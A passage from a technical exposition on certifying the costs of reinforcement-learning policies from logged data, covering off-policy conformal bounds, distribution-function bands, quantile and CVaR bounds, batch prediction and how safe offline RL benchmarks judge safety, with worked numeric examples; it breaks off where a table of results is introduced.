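Suppose the engineer in the driving example believes the behaviour policy takes the fast route 8% of the time, when the true figure is 4%. With the estimated weights, policy B appears to take the fast route in about 24% of episodes instead of 40%, so coverage can fall short of its target by at most 16 percentage points. In a large log, the 95% bound is still 40 and covers every episode. But the 75% bound is 5 and covers only 60% of episodes, a shortfall of 15 points, which is close to the maximum.

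By the same reasoning, episodes that the behaviour policy could never produce do limited damage to the bound's coverage. If they make up 3% of the target policy's episodes and the other weights are right, a 95% bound still covers at least 92% of the target policy's episodes. This is an advantage over the weighted average of costs, where the missing 3% could account for most of the expected cost.

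Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect of wrong and missing weights using 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. The model predicted an encoded version of the next camera image, so these are one-step predictions, not episode costs. They kept the model fixed and made large movements much more common in testing than in calibration. Ordinary 90% intervals then covered 55.0% of outcomes. Exact weights raised coverage to 91.0%, and weights learned by a classifier that distinguished calibration inputs from test inputs raised it to 90.9%.

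Mittal and Gupta also tried capping every weight at 5, and coverage dropped to 83.8%. Thomas and colleagues could safely cap large weighted returns, but capping the weights in a conformal bound gives too little weight to the episodes that most distinguish the target policy. If those episodes have high costs, the bound is too low.

Outcome probabilities can be harder to estimate than action probabilities. Taufiq and colleagues need the probability of an outcome under each policy, so they fit a model of the outcome given the context and action, then average it over the actions each policy would choose. The weight is the ratio of the two probabilities, so some errors in the model cancel. For example, the weight doesn't change if the model overstates the probability of an outcome by the same factor for every action. In one simulation with 5,000 calibration points, at the largest change of policy,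 intervals taken straight from the outcome model covered 87% of outcomes, compared with 91% for weighted conformal intervals and 85% for ordinary conformal intervals.

The same simulation shows the benefit of adapting to the context. Taufiq and colleagues compared their conformal intervals with intervals taken from a weighted estimate of the whole outcome distribution, which are the same for every user. At the largest change of policy, the conformal intervals averaged 10.0 in length, compared with 43.1 for the others.

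Two results count against the method. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the coverage of Taufiq and colleagues' intervals fell short when the outcome model was wrong, while Zhang and colleagues' own method, which relies on action probabilities, kept its coverage. Taufiq and colleagues found that coverage also fell short when the two policies rarely chose similar actions, because the weight estimates became poor. With the true weights, the intervals had the required 90% coverage in those cases and were no wider. *Conformal Policy Control* describes the difficulty of evaluating such weights as the main obstacle to using conformal prediction in practice when the data distribution changes. The obstacle is much smaller for an operator who controls the behaviour policy and logs its action probabilities.

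### Returns that never finish

So far, each calibration episode has had a known total. Some processes have no natural end, and their return is an infinite sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. No log contains such a return in full, so *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) constructs approximate returns to calibrate on.

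They first train a model on part of the data to predict the whole distribution of returns from any state. For each calibration state, they add up the next k observed rewards, with discounting, and draw the rest of the return at random from the model's prediction for the state reached after k steps. The error is the distance between this approximate return and the model's average return for the starting state. To correct for the change of policy, they sample calibration segments with probability proportional to a weight that covers only k steps, together with a correction for how often each state occurs. They compute an interval from each of many such samples and combine the intervals into one.

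The choice of k decides how much the method relies on the model. For large calibration sets, Gan and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − (half the average weight error) − √(2LγᵏW).

L is the maximum of the return's probability density. W is the model's error in the worst state, measured as the average distance probability must move to turn the predicted return distribution into the true one. A larger k shrinks the last term because the model's part of the return counts for less, but it also puts more steps into each weight, which makes the weights harder to estimate.

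Gan and colleagues tested this on a process with two states, a discount factor of 0.8 and random rewards that average 2 in one state and 1 in the other. They used 400 sequences of 30 steps each. In the off-policy case, the probability of leaving the first state rose from 0.4 to 0.5, and the probability of leaving the second fell from 0.8 to 0.7. The table gives averages over 100 runs at a nominal level of 90%.

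| Observed steps, k | Coverage, same policy | Length, same policy | Coverage, changed policy | Length, changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.78 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.24 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 91% | 8.56 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 92% | 9.00 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.50 | 94% | 9.26 |

With one observed step, the intervals rely heavily on the model and their coverage is too low. With longer rollouts, coverage is higher than necessary and the intervals are up to 22% wider, so Gan and colleagues recommend a k of 2 or 3. The intervals widen just as much when the policy stays the same, so the policy weights can't be the main reason. The policy change in this test was also small, so it tested the weighting only mildly. On a 20-step version of the task, Gan and colleagues' intervals had better coverage and were narrower than those of an earlier method by Foffano and colleagues,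 which weights whole episodes.

Infinite returns weaken the argument that predictions are easy to check, because no held-out return is ever complete. The method has a setting that controls how it combines the intervals from different samples. With k = 2 and a changed policy, moving this setting from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced coverage from 96% to 91% and the average interval length from 10.17 to 8.07. Gan and colleagues chose its value by simulating sequences long enough to give accurate returns. An engineer with only a log of short sequences cannot do that, and would have to trust the model for the unobserved part of the return.

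### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The coverage guarantee is an average over patients, so it may not hold for the individual patient with whom the case for prediction began. A 90% interval could cover every outcome for nine tenths of the population and none for the rest. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that when starting states are continuous, guaranteeing coverage at each state for every possible distribution requires intervals of infinite expected length. An engineer can instead calibrate separately for a few large groups, such as age bands, if each group has enough data.

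Coverage can also differ greatly between outcomes. Taufiq and colleagues applied their method to a data set of web search results with relevance scores from 0 to 4. The prediction sets contained the true score in 89.6% of cases, close to the target of 90%. Coverage was 95% when the true score was 4, as it was in 3,893 of the 5,000 test cases, but only 53% when the true score was 1. A version that calibrated each score separately covered every score at least 92.8% of the time and raised overall coverage to 94.1%.

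The coverage percentage is also an average over calibration sets, although PAC off-policy prediction adds a guarantee that the coverage holds with a stated probability over the draw of the calibration data. Over 10,000 episodes, a bound with exactly 95% coverage will still miss about 500.

More calibration data does not shrink the interval to a point, so policy B's upper bound stays at 40 however long the log is. A better forecast can narrow the interval, except where the remaining variation is due to chance. If traffic at the start of a trip determined which route policy B took, a model that used traffic data could predict 5 for some trips and 40 for others.

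This makes prediction intervals poor at detecting small differences between policies. In the advertising example from Thomas and colleagues, the new policy raised expected clicks per user from 0.0765 to 0.086. Clicks are whole numbers, so at most 8.6% of users click under either policy. With enough data, the 90% upper bound on one user's clicks is zero for both policies, so it doesn't show the improvement.

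The guarantee also doesn't limit how large the costs outside the interval can be. If policy A's rare episodes cost a million each instead of 1,000, its expected cost would rise from 29.8 to about 20,000, but the 95% upper bound from 100 calibration episodes would still usually be 10.

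## The case for bounding a cost quantile or tail average

Safety rules often limit how frequently a policy may exceed its budget, or how bad its worst episodes may be. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) gives the example of an operator who chooses which language model answers each request and may need evidence that at least 99% of requests stay within a cost budget. A bound on expected cost does not provide that evidence. Policy B, for example, meets a budget of 25 on average but exceeds it in 40% of episodes. A prediction bound comes closer, but the share of breaches may be higher than 5% for the operator's particular calibration set.

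The operator needs a confidence bound on the exceedance probability, the cost quantile or the CVaR. These are fixed properties of the policy, as the mean is, but they depend mainly on the high-cost end of the distribution. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, point out that a clinician may prefer a treatment that works slightly less well on average if its results vary much less, because severe adverse events are then rarer.

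### Counting breaches

Suppose that at most a share ε of episodes may cost more than d. This rule has three equivalent forms:

P(C > d) ≤ ε,  q(1 − ε) ≤ d,  E[B] ≤ ε,

where B is 1 if C > d and 0 otherwise. If F(d) ≥ 1 − ε, then d is one of the levels that at least a share 1 − ε of episodes stay within, and q(1 − ε), the smallest such level, cannot be above d. Conversely, if q(1 − ε) ≤ d, then F(d) is at least F(q(1 − ε)), which is at least 1 − ε. The third form uses the 0-or-1 cost introduced earlier, which needs no cap.

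In the earlier sample of 1,000 independent episodes of policy A, 20 exceeded the budget of 25, and Hoeffding's bound of 5.9% was too high to certify a 5% limit. The inequality allows for the largest variance a variable between 0 and 1 can have, which occurs when breaches happen half the time, whereas the variance is much lower when breaches are this rare.

The Clopper–Pearson bound instead uses the exact distribution of the number of breaches in 1,000 episodes, which is binomial with exceedance probability p. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which the probability of 20 or fewer breaches is at least 5%. Voráček and Orabona describe this as inverting the binomial distribution function. Here the bound is 2.9%, the same as with Gaffke's method, and policy A passes. If its true exceedance probability were 5%, the chance of 20 or fewer breaches would be below one in a million. With 1,000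 episodes, a policy meets the 5% limit under Clopper–Pearson with up to 38 breaches, but under Hoeffding's inequality with only up to 11.

### Estimating the whole distribution from another policy's log

With logged episodes from a behaviour policy, each breach is weighted by a likelihood ratio, so the binomial distribution no longer applies. The engineer can still bound the mean of wB with the methods for weighted means. If more than one breach limit is of interest, *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) proposes estimating the target policy's whole distribution function and deriving everything else from it. The paper states the method for returns, whose lower tail corresponds to the upper tail of costs.

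The estimate at each cost level c is a weighted count of the logged episodes that cost c or less:

F̂(c) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ 1{Cᵢ ≤ c}.

The indicator 1{Cᵢ ≤ c} is 1 if Cᵢ ≤ c and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason that the weighted average cost is. Chandak and colleagues also prove that the largest error over all cost levels goes to zero as the log grows.

In a finite log, F̂ may not be a proper distribution function. Suppose the log from the driving example has 1,000 episodes, and 50 of them are fast rather than the expected 40. The 950 slow episodes each have a weight of 0.625, so F̂(5) is 0.594. The fast ones each have a weight of 10 and add 0.5, so F̂(40) is 1.094. With only 30 fast episodes, F̂(40) would be 0.906. Dividing by the total weight instead of n makes F̂(40) exactly 1 but introduces some bias.

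To turn the estimate into a guarantee, Chandak and colleagues pick a few cost levels, which they call key points. At each one, F(c) is the mean of w·1{C ≤ c}, so an off-policy confidence interval for a mean, such as the one by Thomas and colleagues, is also an interval for F(c). If the error rates of these intervals add up to 5%, the probability that they are all correct is at least 95%.

Because a distribution function never decreases, the limits at the key points also bound F at every other cost. If F(10) is at least 0.9, for example, so is F at every higher cost. The lower edge of the band at cost c is therefore the highest lower limit among key points at or below c, and the upper edge is the lowest upper limit among key points at or above c. Both edges are step functions. With 95% confidence, the true F lies between them at every cost.

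### Reading bounds off the band

An upper bound on any property of the distribution is the largest value that property takes among the distribution functions inside the band. For the mean, quantiles and CVaR of cost, that worst case is the lower edge, which puts as much probability as the band allows on high costs. Write S(c) = 1 − F(c) for the exceedance probability at c, and D for the highest possible cost. With costs that are never negative,

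mean = ∫ S(c) dc,  CVaR = ∫ min{S(c)/α, 1} dc,

where both integrals run from 0 to D and α is the tail share. On a graph, the mean is the area between the curve F and the line at height 1. CVaR uses only the strip of that area above height 1 − α, divided by α. To read off the 95% quantile, follow the line at height 0.95 until it meets the curve.

Policy A illustrates the whole procedure with a single key point, fixed in advance at a cost of 10. The data are again 1,000 of its own episodes, 20 of which cost 1000. By Clopper–Pearson, F(10) is at least 1 − 0.02893. The lower edge is therefore 0 below 10, about 0.971 from 10 up to 1000, and 1 at 1000. It reaches 0.95 at a cost of 10, so the bound on the 95% quantile is 10. The bound on the mean is 10 + 990 × 0.02893 = 38.6, and the bound on CVaR for the worst 5% is 10 + 990 × 0.02893/0.05, or about 583. These bounds hold together with 95% confidence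 because they are all valid whenever the limit at the key point is correct.

More key points give a more detailed band, but each takes a share of the 5% error rate. The table compares the single point with seven equally weighted ones, six of which are useless because policy A has only two possible costs. The last column uses the single key point and the same data but raises the assumed cap on cost from 1000 to a million.

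| Property of policy A | True value | One key point | Seven key points | One key point, cap of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of exceeding 25 | 2% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| 95% cost quantile | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost | 29.8 | 38.6 | 43.3 | about 28,900 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 406 | 583 | 676 | about 579,000 |

A band that covers every quantity at once is wider than a bound for one quantity, though only slightly in this case. An engineer who only has to certify the probability of breaching one limit should bound it directly rather than compute the band. Chandak and colleagues reduce the extra width by using 5% of the log to choose the positions and error rates of the key points and the rest to compute the band. If only CVaR matters, the same search can minimise the CVaR bound instead of the area of the band, which moves the key points towards the tail.

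In their experiments, the band's generality often weakened its bounds only slightly. They tested the method on a simulator of diabetes treatment, a simulated recommender system and a navigation task with partial observations. The band's bounds on the mean were competitive with those of Thomas and colleagues, which apply only to the mean. To bound the variance, the band sometimes needed only a tenth as much data as an earlier specialised method, whose formula squares a weighted average and so compounds the effect of large weights. Bounds on variance and CVaR took more data to tighten than bounds on the median. Resampling the log gave much tighter intervals, but without guaranteed coverage.

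Upper bounds on cost have the further advantage of needing only the lower edge. Like the earlier bound on savings, this edge can be computed without knowing the maximum weight. It in effect assigns the highest possible cost to episodes that the behaviour policy could never produce. Changes in the environment are also easy to allow for if their size is known. If the new distribution function differs from the old one by at most one percentage point at any cost, lowering the edge by one point keeps it valid, and policy A's bound on breaches rises from 2.9% to 3.9%.

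### One error bound for many risk measures

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, use the same weighted estimate for single-step decisions but derive a different kind of guarantee. They cap the estimate at 1 and bound its largest error over all cost levels. With probability at least 1 − δ, that error is at most

4 w_max ln(4/δ)/n + 2 √( 2 w₂ ln(4/δ)/n ),

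where w_max is the largest weight and w₂ the average squared weight. A risk measure is *Lipschitz* if changing the distribution function by at most e at every cost changes the measure by at most Le, for some constant L. Multiplying the error bound by L therefore gives a bound for the measure. L is D for the mean, 3D² for the variance and D/α for CVaR. The last of these follows from the integral for CVaR: an error of e in S(c) becomes an error of up to e/α, at costs from 0 to D.

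Quantiles are not on the list because a tiny change in F can change a quantile greatly. If 4.9% of a policy's episodes cost 1000 and the rest cost 10, its 95% quantile is 10. If 5.1% cost 1000, the quantile is 1000. There is therefore no general rate at which the error in an estimated quantile shrinks, but Chandak and colleagues' band still provides a valid bound on the quantile.

A guarantee this general is loose in practice. In the driving log, w_max is 10 and w₂ is 4.375. With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the error bound on F is 0.57, so for costs between 0 and 40, the mean is known only to within 23. With 100,000 episodes, the bound falls to 0.041, so the mean is known to within 1.6, but the CVaR of the worst 5% is known only to within 33.

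For tasks with many steps, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) show in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* that some of this looseness is unavoidable. In the worst case, no method can estimate CVaR with an average error smaller than a constant times (D/α)√(w₂/n), where w₂ now refers to whole-episode weights. Because of the factor 1/α, this limit is about twenty times as large for the average of the worst 5% of episodes as for the mean of all episodes.

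Their main contribution is a doubly robust estimate, which uses a fitted model to reduce the variance. The model predicts the probability F̄ that the remaining cost will be at most c, given the current state, or given the state and action. Working backwards from the end of each logged episode, the estimate at step h is

F̂ₕ(c) = F̄(c | sₕ) + wₕ [ F̂ₕ₊₁(c − xₕ) − F̄(c | sₕ, aₕ) ],

where xₕ is the cost of that step and wₕ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that one action. After spending xₕ, the episode has c − xₕ left, which is why the next estimate uses that level. If the model is good, the bracket is small on average and the weights have less to multiply. If it is bad, the correction still makes the estimate unbiased.

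The tests used two 200-step tasks. In Cliffwalk, an agent has to take a short path along a slippery, high-cost cliff edge, and in Simglucose, it has to keep a simulated patient's blood glucose in a healthy range. The behaviour policy mixed the target policy with random actions. In both tasks, the doubly robust estimates of the distribution, the mean and CVaR had lower errors than estimates based on weights alone, although estimates from the model alone could be more accurate in very small samples.

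These are errors of estimates, though, not widths of certified bounds. The proven error bound for the doubly robust method grows with w_max to the power of the number of steps, and an accurate model does not tighten it. Even if the largest single-step weight is only 1.1, that factor is about 190 million after 200 steps. For long episodes, the method may estimate a policy's tail risk well without being able to certify it.

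### Tighter certificates from the same log

Without weights, counting the episodes that exceed a budget is equivalent to counting those that stay within it. With weights, the count of episodes within budget can be much noisier. Suppose a behaviour policy picks the target policy's action one time in five, so that every logged episode has a weight of 5 or 0, and the target policy breaches its budget 2% of the time. In 1,000 logged episodes, the number in which the two policies' actions match varies around 200. The weighted share of episodes within budget therefore has a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, which is more than the whole 5% allowance. The weighted share of breaches has a standard deviation of only 1.0 points, because it depends only on the few episodes that both match and breach.

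Huang and colleagues introduced the estimate based on exceedances for this reason, and in Cliffwalk it was far more accurate for the mean and for CVaR. Bourigault and Bourigault have since worked out how much the choice of estimate matters for certification in a family of problems where the log rarely contains the relevant actions. In these problems, a method that keeps only the weighted within-budget indicators needs more data by a factor of about (1 − ε)/ε, however well it analyses them. That factor is 19 for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

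The log's summary needs only two more totals to supply the missing information. If it also records the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares, subtraction gives the exceedance sums exactly. Bourigault and Bourigault tried to certify one of 32 rules for choosing a model on RouterBench, a dataset of 36,481 prompts with answers from five language models. With a 5% limit, they needed about 1,900 logged requests to succeed 90% of the time when they bounded exceedances, and 26,700 when they bounded the within-budget share using the same type of inequality. With a 1% limit, they needed 8,600 and more than 300,000, respectively.

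The certificates also account for choosing the rule after looking at the data, by dividing the error rate among the candidates. A version without this and related corrections wrongly certified rules about 10% of the time, when the nominal rate was 5%. In a separate test on mathematics problems, the certified upper bound on the share of answers exceeding the token budget was 9.7%, and 5.1% of 2,000 new answers exceeded it.

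Counting exceedances can give a noisier estimate than counting within-budget episodes. In the driving example, costly episodes have large weights, so with 1,000 episodes the estimated share of breaches has a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the within-budget share. Huang and colleagues suggest using whichever estimate has the lower sample variance at each cost level. The exceedance bound also assumes a known maximum weight and a behaviour policy that can produce every relevant episode, while the lower edge of a band needs neither assumption. If the log omits some dangerous actions, the bound on breaches may be too low.

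In recent work, Wan and colleagues relax these assumptions for single-step decisions. They bound the distribution function even when weights are unbounded or the log has no examples of the target policy's action in some contexts. They can assign the worst outcome to those contexts. Their bounds hold for a class of policies at once, so they still hold for the policy a learner selects after searching the class.

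*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a band that does not require a fixed sample size. The band is valid at every cost and at all times, so an operator can check it daily and stop collecting data as soon as the policy passes. Each new observation falls in a gap between earlier ones and splits it. The band's width at a given cost depends on how many times the gap containing that cost has been split. For independent observations from a continuous distribution, that number grows only logarithmically with the sample size. A version for weighted data needs no maximum weight. If the environment or the policy changes over time, the band describes the average distribution so far, which may differ from the next episode's distribution.

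Two other methods improve estimates but do not provide guaranteed bounds. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, estimate the entire return distribution with neural networks, and show that this requires no more data than conventional methods need to estimate only the policy's value. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, study workflows whose parts can be run separately, and concentrate testing on the parts that most affect the tail. On a financial question-answering task with six model calls per review, the mean squared error of their CVaR estimate was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than with ordinary full runs.

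### How bad the breaches are

A breach limit controls frequency, not severity, as Bourigault and Bourigault acknowledge about their own certificate.

Quantiles also do not add across episodes. The 95% quantile is 10 for one episode of policy A but 1020 for the total of three independent episodes, because the chance that at least one of them costs 1000 is 5.9%. CVaR is *subadditive*, meaning the CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. An operator can therefore give each part of a system its own CVaR limit, and the sum of those limits is a valid limit for the whole.

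CVaR is the natural choice when severity matters. It is never below the quantile at the same level, so a policy with a CVaR of at most d also meets the corresponding breach limit. But bounding CVaR again requires a cap on cost, as the last column of the earlier table shows. With the same 1,000 episodes, raising the assumed cap to a million raised the CVaR bound from 583 to about 579,000, while the bounds on breaches and the quantile did not change. Chandak and colleagues note that a lower bound on the CVaR of returns similarly requires knowing the worst possible return.

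*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* has a formula that makes the role of the cap explicit. The 2026 paper considers n independent costs that never exceed b, and sets e = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). If e is smaller than the tail share α, then with probability above 1 − δ

CVaR_α ≤ (1 − e/α) × (average of the worst α − e of the sample) + (e/α) × b.

The formula moves a share e of the probability to the maximum possible cost, in case the sample missed costs that high. With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, e is 0.0387, which is 77% of the probability in a 5% tail. If the maximum cost were 1,000, the CVaR bound would be 774 even if every recorded episode cost nothing. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) uses bounds by Thomas and Learned-Miller that are tighter than earlier ones but also assume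 a finite maximum cost.

An engineer with no credible cap on an episode's cost can instead limit how often costs exceed each of several levels, such as at most 5% of episodes above 25 and at most 0.1% above 500. Policy A meets the first limit and fails the second. Stricter limits need more data. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of episodes exceed 500 takes about 3,000 episodes with none above 500, and more if the 5% error rate is split between the limits. Episodes above the highest level can still cost any amount.

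## Which guarantee a cost constraint asks for

A rule such as "keep the cost under 25" leaves open whether low-cost episodes may offset high-cost ones. The fleet operator in the electric car example can offset a high-cost trip with several low-cost ones, so for that operator the rule limits an average. But a driver whose battery runs out halfway can't use the charge left over from last week, and a patient harmed by a treatment isn't helped by another patient's good result. For them, the rule has to limit the cost of single episodes, or the share of episodes that go over. The choice between limiting the mean, the next episode or the tail therefore depends on whether episodes can offset each other, which has to be settled before any statistical analysis.

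Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common types of constraint. Some limit an expected value: the cost of a whole episode, the cost of each step, or the number of visits to unsafe states. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The rest require the total cost, or the cost of every step, to stay under a limit with probability 1. CVaR is not among the seven, but it belongs on the list for anyone concerned with severity. For the cost C of a whole episode, these are the main options:

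| Constraint | In symbols | What certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | μ ≤ d | An upper confidence bound on μ that is at most d |
| Exceedance probability | P(C > d) ≤ ε | An upper confidence bound on P(C > d) that is at most ε, or an upper tolerance bound that is at most d |
| CVaR | CVaR ≤ d | An upper confidence bound on CVaR that is at most d |
| Never exceed | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | Nothing computed from episodes alone |

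None of these constraints requires a prediction interval, because they all concern fixed properties of the policy. The driver needs a different guarantee, that the next episode will probably stay within budget. A prediction bound of at most d supports that guarantee, with the probability taken over the randomness in both the calibration data and the next episode.

A policy that never exceeds d also meets the CVaR limit, and a policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the limits on the mean and on breaches at the same tail share. Wachi and colleagues also bound the chance of entering any unsafe state by the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so holding that number to 0.05 holds the chance to at most 5%. This limit can be far stricter than necessary, because if a policy that enters an unsafe state typically stays there for ten steps, the expected number is about ten times the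 chance.

Wachi and colleagues list six methods for learning from logged data, five of which limit the expected cost of a whole episode. They attribute this constraint's popularity to its mathematical form, which matches that of expected reward, so an algorithm can combine the two in a single objective. This is a good reason for algorithm designers to prefer the constraint, but weak evidence of what a hospital or a regulator means by a limit. Wachi and colleagues advise choosing a constraint according to the level of safety the problem requires, and note that constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually give safer policies with lower rewards.

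### Why data alone cannot certify "never"

If 1,000 episodes all stay within budget, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the exceedance probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. For n such episodes, the bound is about 3/n, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

No other test can do better, for much the same reason that no method can bound a mean without a cap on cost. Suppose two policies are identical except that the first breaches its budget once in a billion episodes and the second never does. A sample of 1,000 episodes from the first will almost never include a breach. A test that wrongly certifies the first policy at most 5% of the time can therefore certify the second only about 5% of the time, so it does about as well as certifying 5% of policies at random.

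A guarantee that no episode will ever exceed the budget therefore has to come from other knowledge, such as a cap on cost that follows from the task and is no higher than the budget. If the policy and environment are deterministic and there are only a few possible starting states, an engineer can check by running the policy once from each state.

The system can also enforce the limit while it runs. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that an episode stays within budget exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget, provided costs are never negative. With a budget of 25 and 20 already spent, a controller would block any action that might cost more than 5. This works if the controller has the correct maximum cost for each action and always has a permitted action left, such as stopping at no cost. If a maximum is set too low, the episode can go over budget.

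### From one episode to many

The number of episodes that a promise covers links prediction intervals to confidence intervals. The average cost of the next m episodes varies around μ with variance σ²/m, and the average of the n past episodes varies around μ with variance σ²/n. If costs are normal and σ is known, the 95% interval for the average of the next m episodes therefore extends

1.96 σ √(1/m + 1/n)

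to either side of the past average. With σ = 10 and 100 past episodes, the half-width is 19.7 for m = 1, 6.5 for m = 10 and 2.8 for m = 100, and it approaches 1.96 as m grows. The first figure belongs to the ordinary prediction interval and the last to the confidence interval for the mean. An operator who planned 100 more episodes and used the confidence interval would find their average inside it only about 83% of the time.

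Which of the two example policies is safer also depends on the number of episodes. The table gives the probability that the average cost of the next m independent episodes exceeds 25.

| Number of future episodes, m | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 85% | practically 0 |

Policy A is a much better choice than policy B for one episode, but a much worse one for 100. At ten episodes, they are about equally risky. People who disagree about which policy to choose may agree on the budget and on every fact about the two policies, but have different numbers of episodes in mind.

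Neither policy has normally distributed costs, so the formula above is unreliable for small m. *Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2025) avoids assuming normality by extending the rank argument of conformal prediction to several future outcomes at once. Suppose three past episodes cost 5, 8 and 12, no episode can cost more than 40, and an operator wants an upper bound on the average of the next two. If we sort all five costs, the two future ones are equally likely to occupy any of the ten pairs of positions. For each pair, the method replaces each future cost with the smallest past cost above it, or with 40 if there is none.

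In the worst case, which has a probability of 1 in 10, both future costs are above 12. The highest average among the other nine pairs is (12 + 40)/2 = 26, so the average cost of the next two episodes is at most 26 with a probability of at least 90%. The same data would give a 90% bound of 40 for the cost of a single future episode.

For larger samples, one option is to order the possible arrangements by the sum of the future costs' ranks and keep the lowest 95%. The guarantee needs only exchangeability. However, when m is 2 or more, the kept arrangements always include some that place a future cost above every past one, so a finite bound on the average again requires a cap on cost. Lee and colleagues prove that the calculation is intractable in general but give efficient algorithms for averages and quantiles.

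When n and m are both very large, they suggest a simpler formula. For independent costs between a and b, the average of the next m episodes is within

(b − a) √( ½ (1/n + 1/m) ln(2/α) )

of the past average with probability at least 1 − α. Past and future contribute here in the same way as in the normal formula. Suppose 1,000 of policy B's own episodes have an average cost of 19, and costs lie between 0 and 40. The 95% upper limit is 36.3 for the average of the next 10 episodes and 24.7 for the next 100, so the data support a budget of 25 for the longer run but not for the shorter one.

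Lee and colleagues also allow for a known change in the distribution of the inputs. They keep each past example with a probability proportional to its likelihood ratio, so the remaining examples follow the new distribution. The same step works for whole episodes. In the driving log, this sampling would keep every fast episode (weight 10) and one slow episode in 16 (weight 0.625). Out of 1,000 logged episodes, about 40 fast and 60 slow would remain, which matches policy B's mix.

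### Counting breaches over repeated runs

A small risk per episode adds up. A policy with a 5% exceedance probability is expected to breach its budget 50 times in 1,000 episodes. If the episodes are independent, its chance of completing 14 in a row without a breach is below 50%, and a 95% chance of completing all 1,000 without one would require an exceedance probability of about 1 in 19,500.

Batch prediction can also limit the number of breaches in a fixed number of future episodes, even if costs have no upper limit. Suppose the operator uses the highest cost in n past episodes as the bound. The probability that none of the next 20 episodes exceeds it is at least n/(n + 20), so a 95% guarantee requires 380 past episodes. If the guarantee allows one breach in the 20 episodes, 68 past episodes are enough. More than one breach then occurs only if the two highest of all 88 costs both belong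 to future episodes, which has a probability of (20/88) × (19/87), or just under 5%.

One breach in 20 is 5%, so this guarantees that at least 95% of the next 20 episodes will stay within the bound. Lee and colleagues show that this kind of guarantee becomes a tolerance bound as m grows. The tolerance version needs 59 past episodes when the highest past cost is the bound. They also compare their method with a cruder one, which makes an ordinary conformal bound strict enough for Markov's inequality to limit the number of breaches. The cruder method would need 399 past episodes for the 20-episode guarantee, more than batch prediction needs to rule out breaches altogether.

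*Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2025) also uses information about each new case. Its method gives a range for the number of items of each class in a batch, such as the number of animals of each species in a set of photographs. To apply it to costs, an engineer would train a model to predict from the starting state whether an episode will go over budget, and the method would convert those predictions into a range for the number of breaches. One version remains valid even if breaches become more common after calibration, provided the distribution of starting states within each class (breach or no breach) stays the same.

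### When the data, the mean and the tail disagree

Researchers who publish in this field usually judge a policy's safety by its average cost. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces *DSRL*, a standard set of benchmark tasks with logged episodes. It divides a policy's measured cost by its budget and counts the policy as safe if the result is below 1. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers test each method at three budgets with three random seeds and average the results.

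"Safe" here therefore describes a sample average, with no confidence bound and no limit on individual episodes. Averaging over budgets can also hide a failure. Costs of 15, 14 and 20 against budgets of 10, 20 and 40 give ratios of 1.5, 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.9, although the policy exceeded the strictest budget by 50%. Keswani and colleagues train their policies to avoid violations in every state, but they test them on this benchmark, whose cost score does not measure whether the policies meet that stricter aim.

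Haroon and Fleming tested their method, Certified Safety Curation, on fifteen of these tasks and reported several of the competing quantities together. The method is for cases where nobody can write down a reliable cost function, but people can say which of two short clips looks safer and whether an episode went over budget. In the experiments, the benchmark's own cost function supplied these judgements. A model trained on the comparisons scores every logged episode, and a random sample of 200 episodes is labelled by whether each went over budget. The method starts with the 15% of episodes with the best scores and tests whether the labels rule out an over-budget share above α = 0.25. As long as the test passes, it admits episodes with worse scores. The final policy learns by imitating the selected episodes.

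The chance of certifying a selection with too many over-budget episodes is at most δ = 0.1. If the first test fails, the method issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection. It issued certificates on four of the fifteen tasks, while the learned policies' mean cost was within budget on twelve. Haroon and Fleming state that they certify the training set and report the policy's cost without bounding it.

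The two results can differ in either direction. A policy can meet its budget without a certificate, because an episode that costs 26 against a budget of 25 counts as a full violation in the training data but barely affects the mean. Imitating mostly within-budget episodes can also produce a policy that is over budget. On the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, but the policy's mean cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even policies trained only on episodes within budget had a mean cost over budget on three of the fifteen tasks.

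Haroon and Fleming ran the policies and computed upper bounds with 90% confidence. The table shows five of the tasks.

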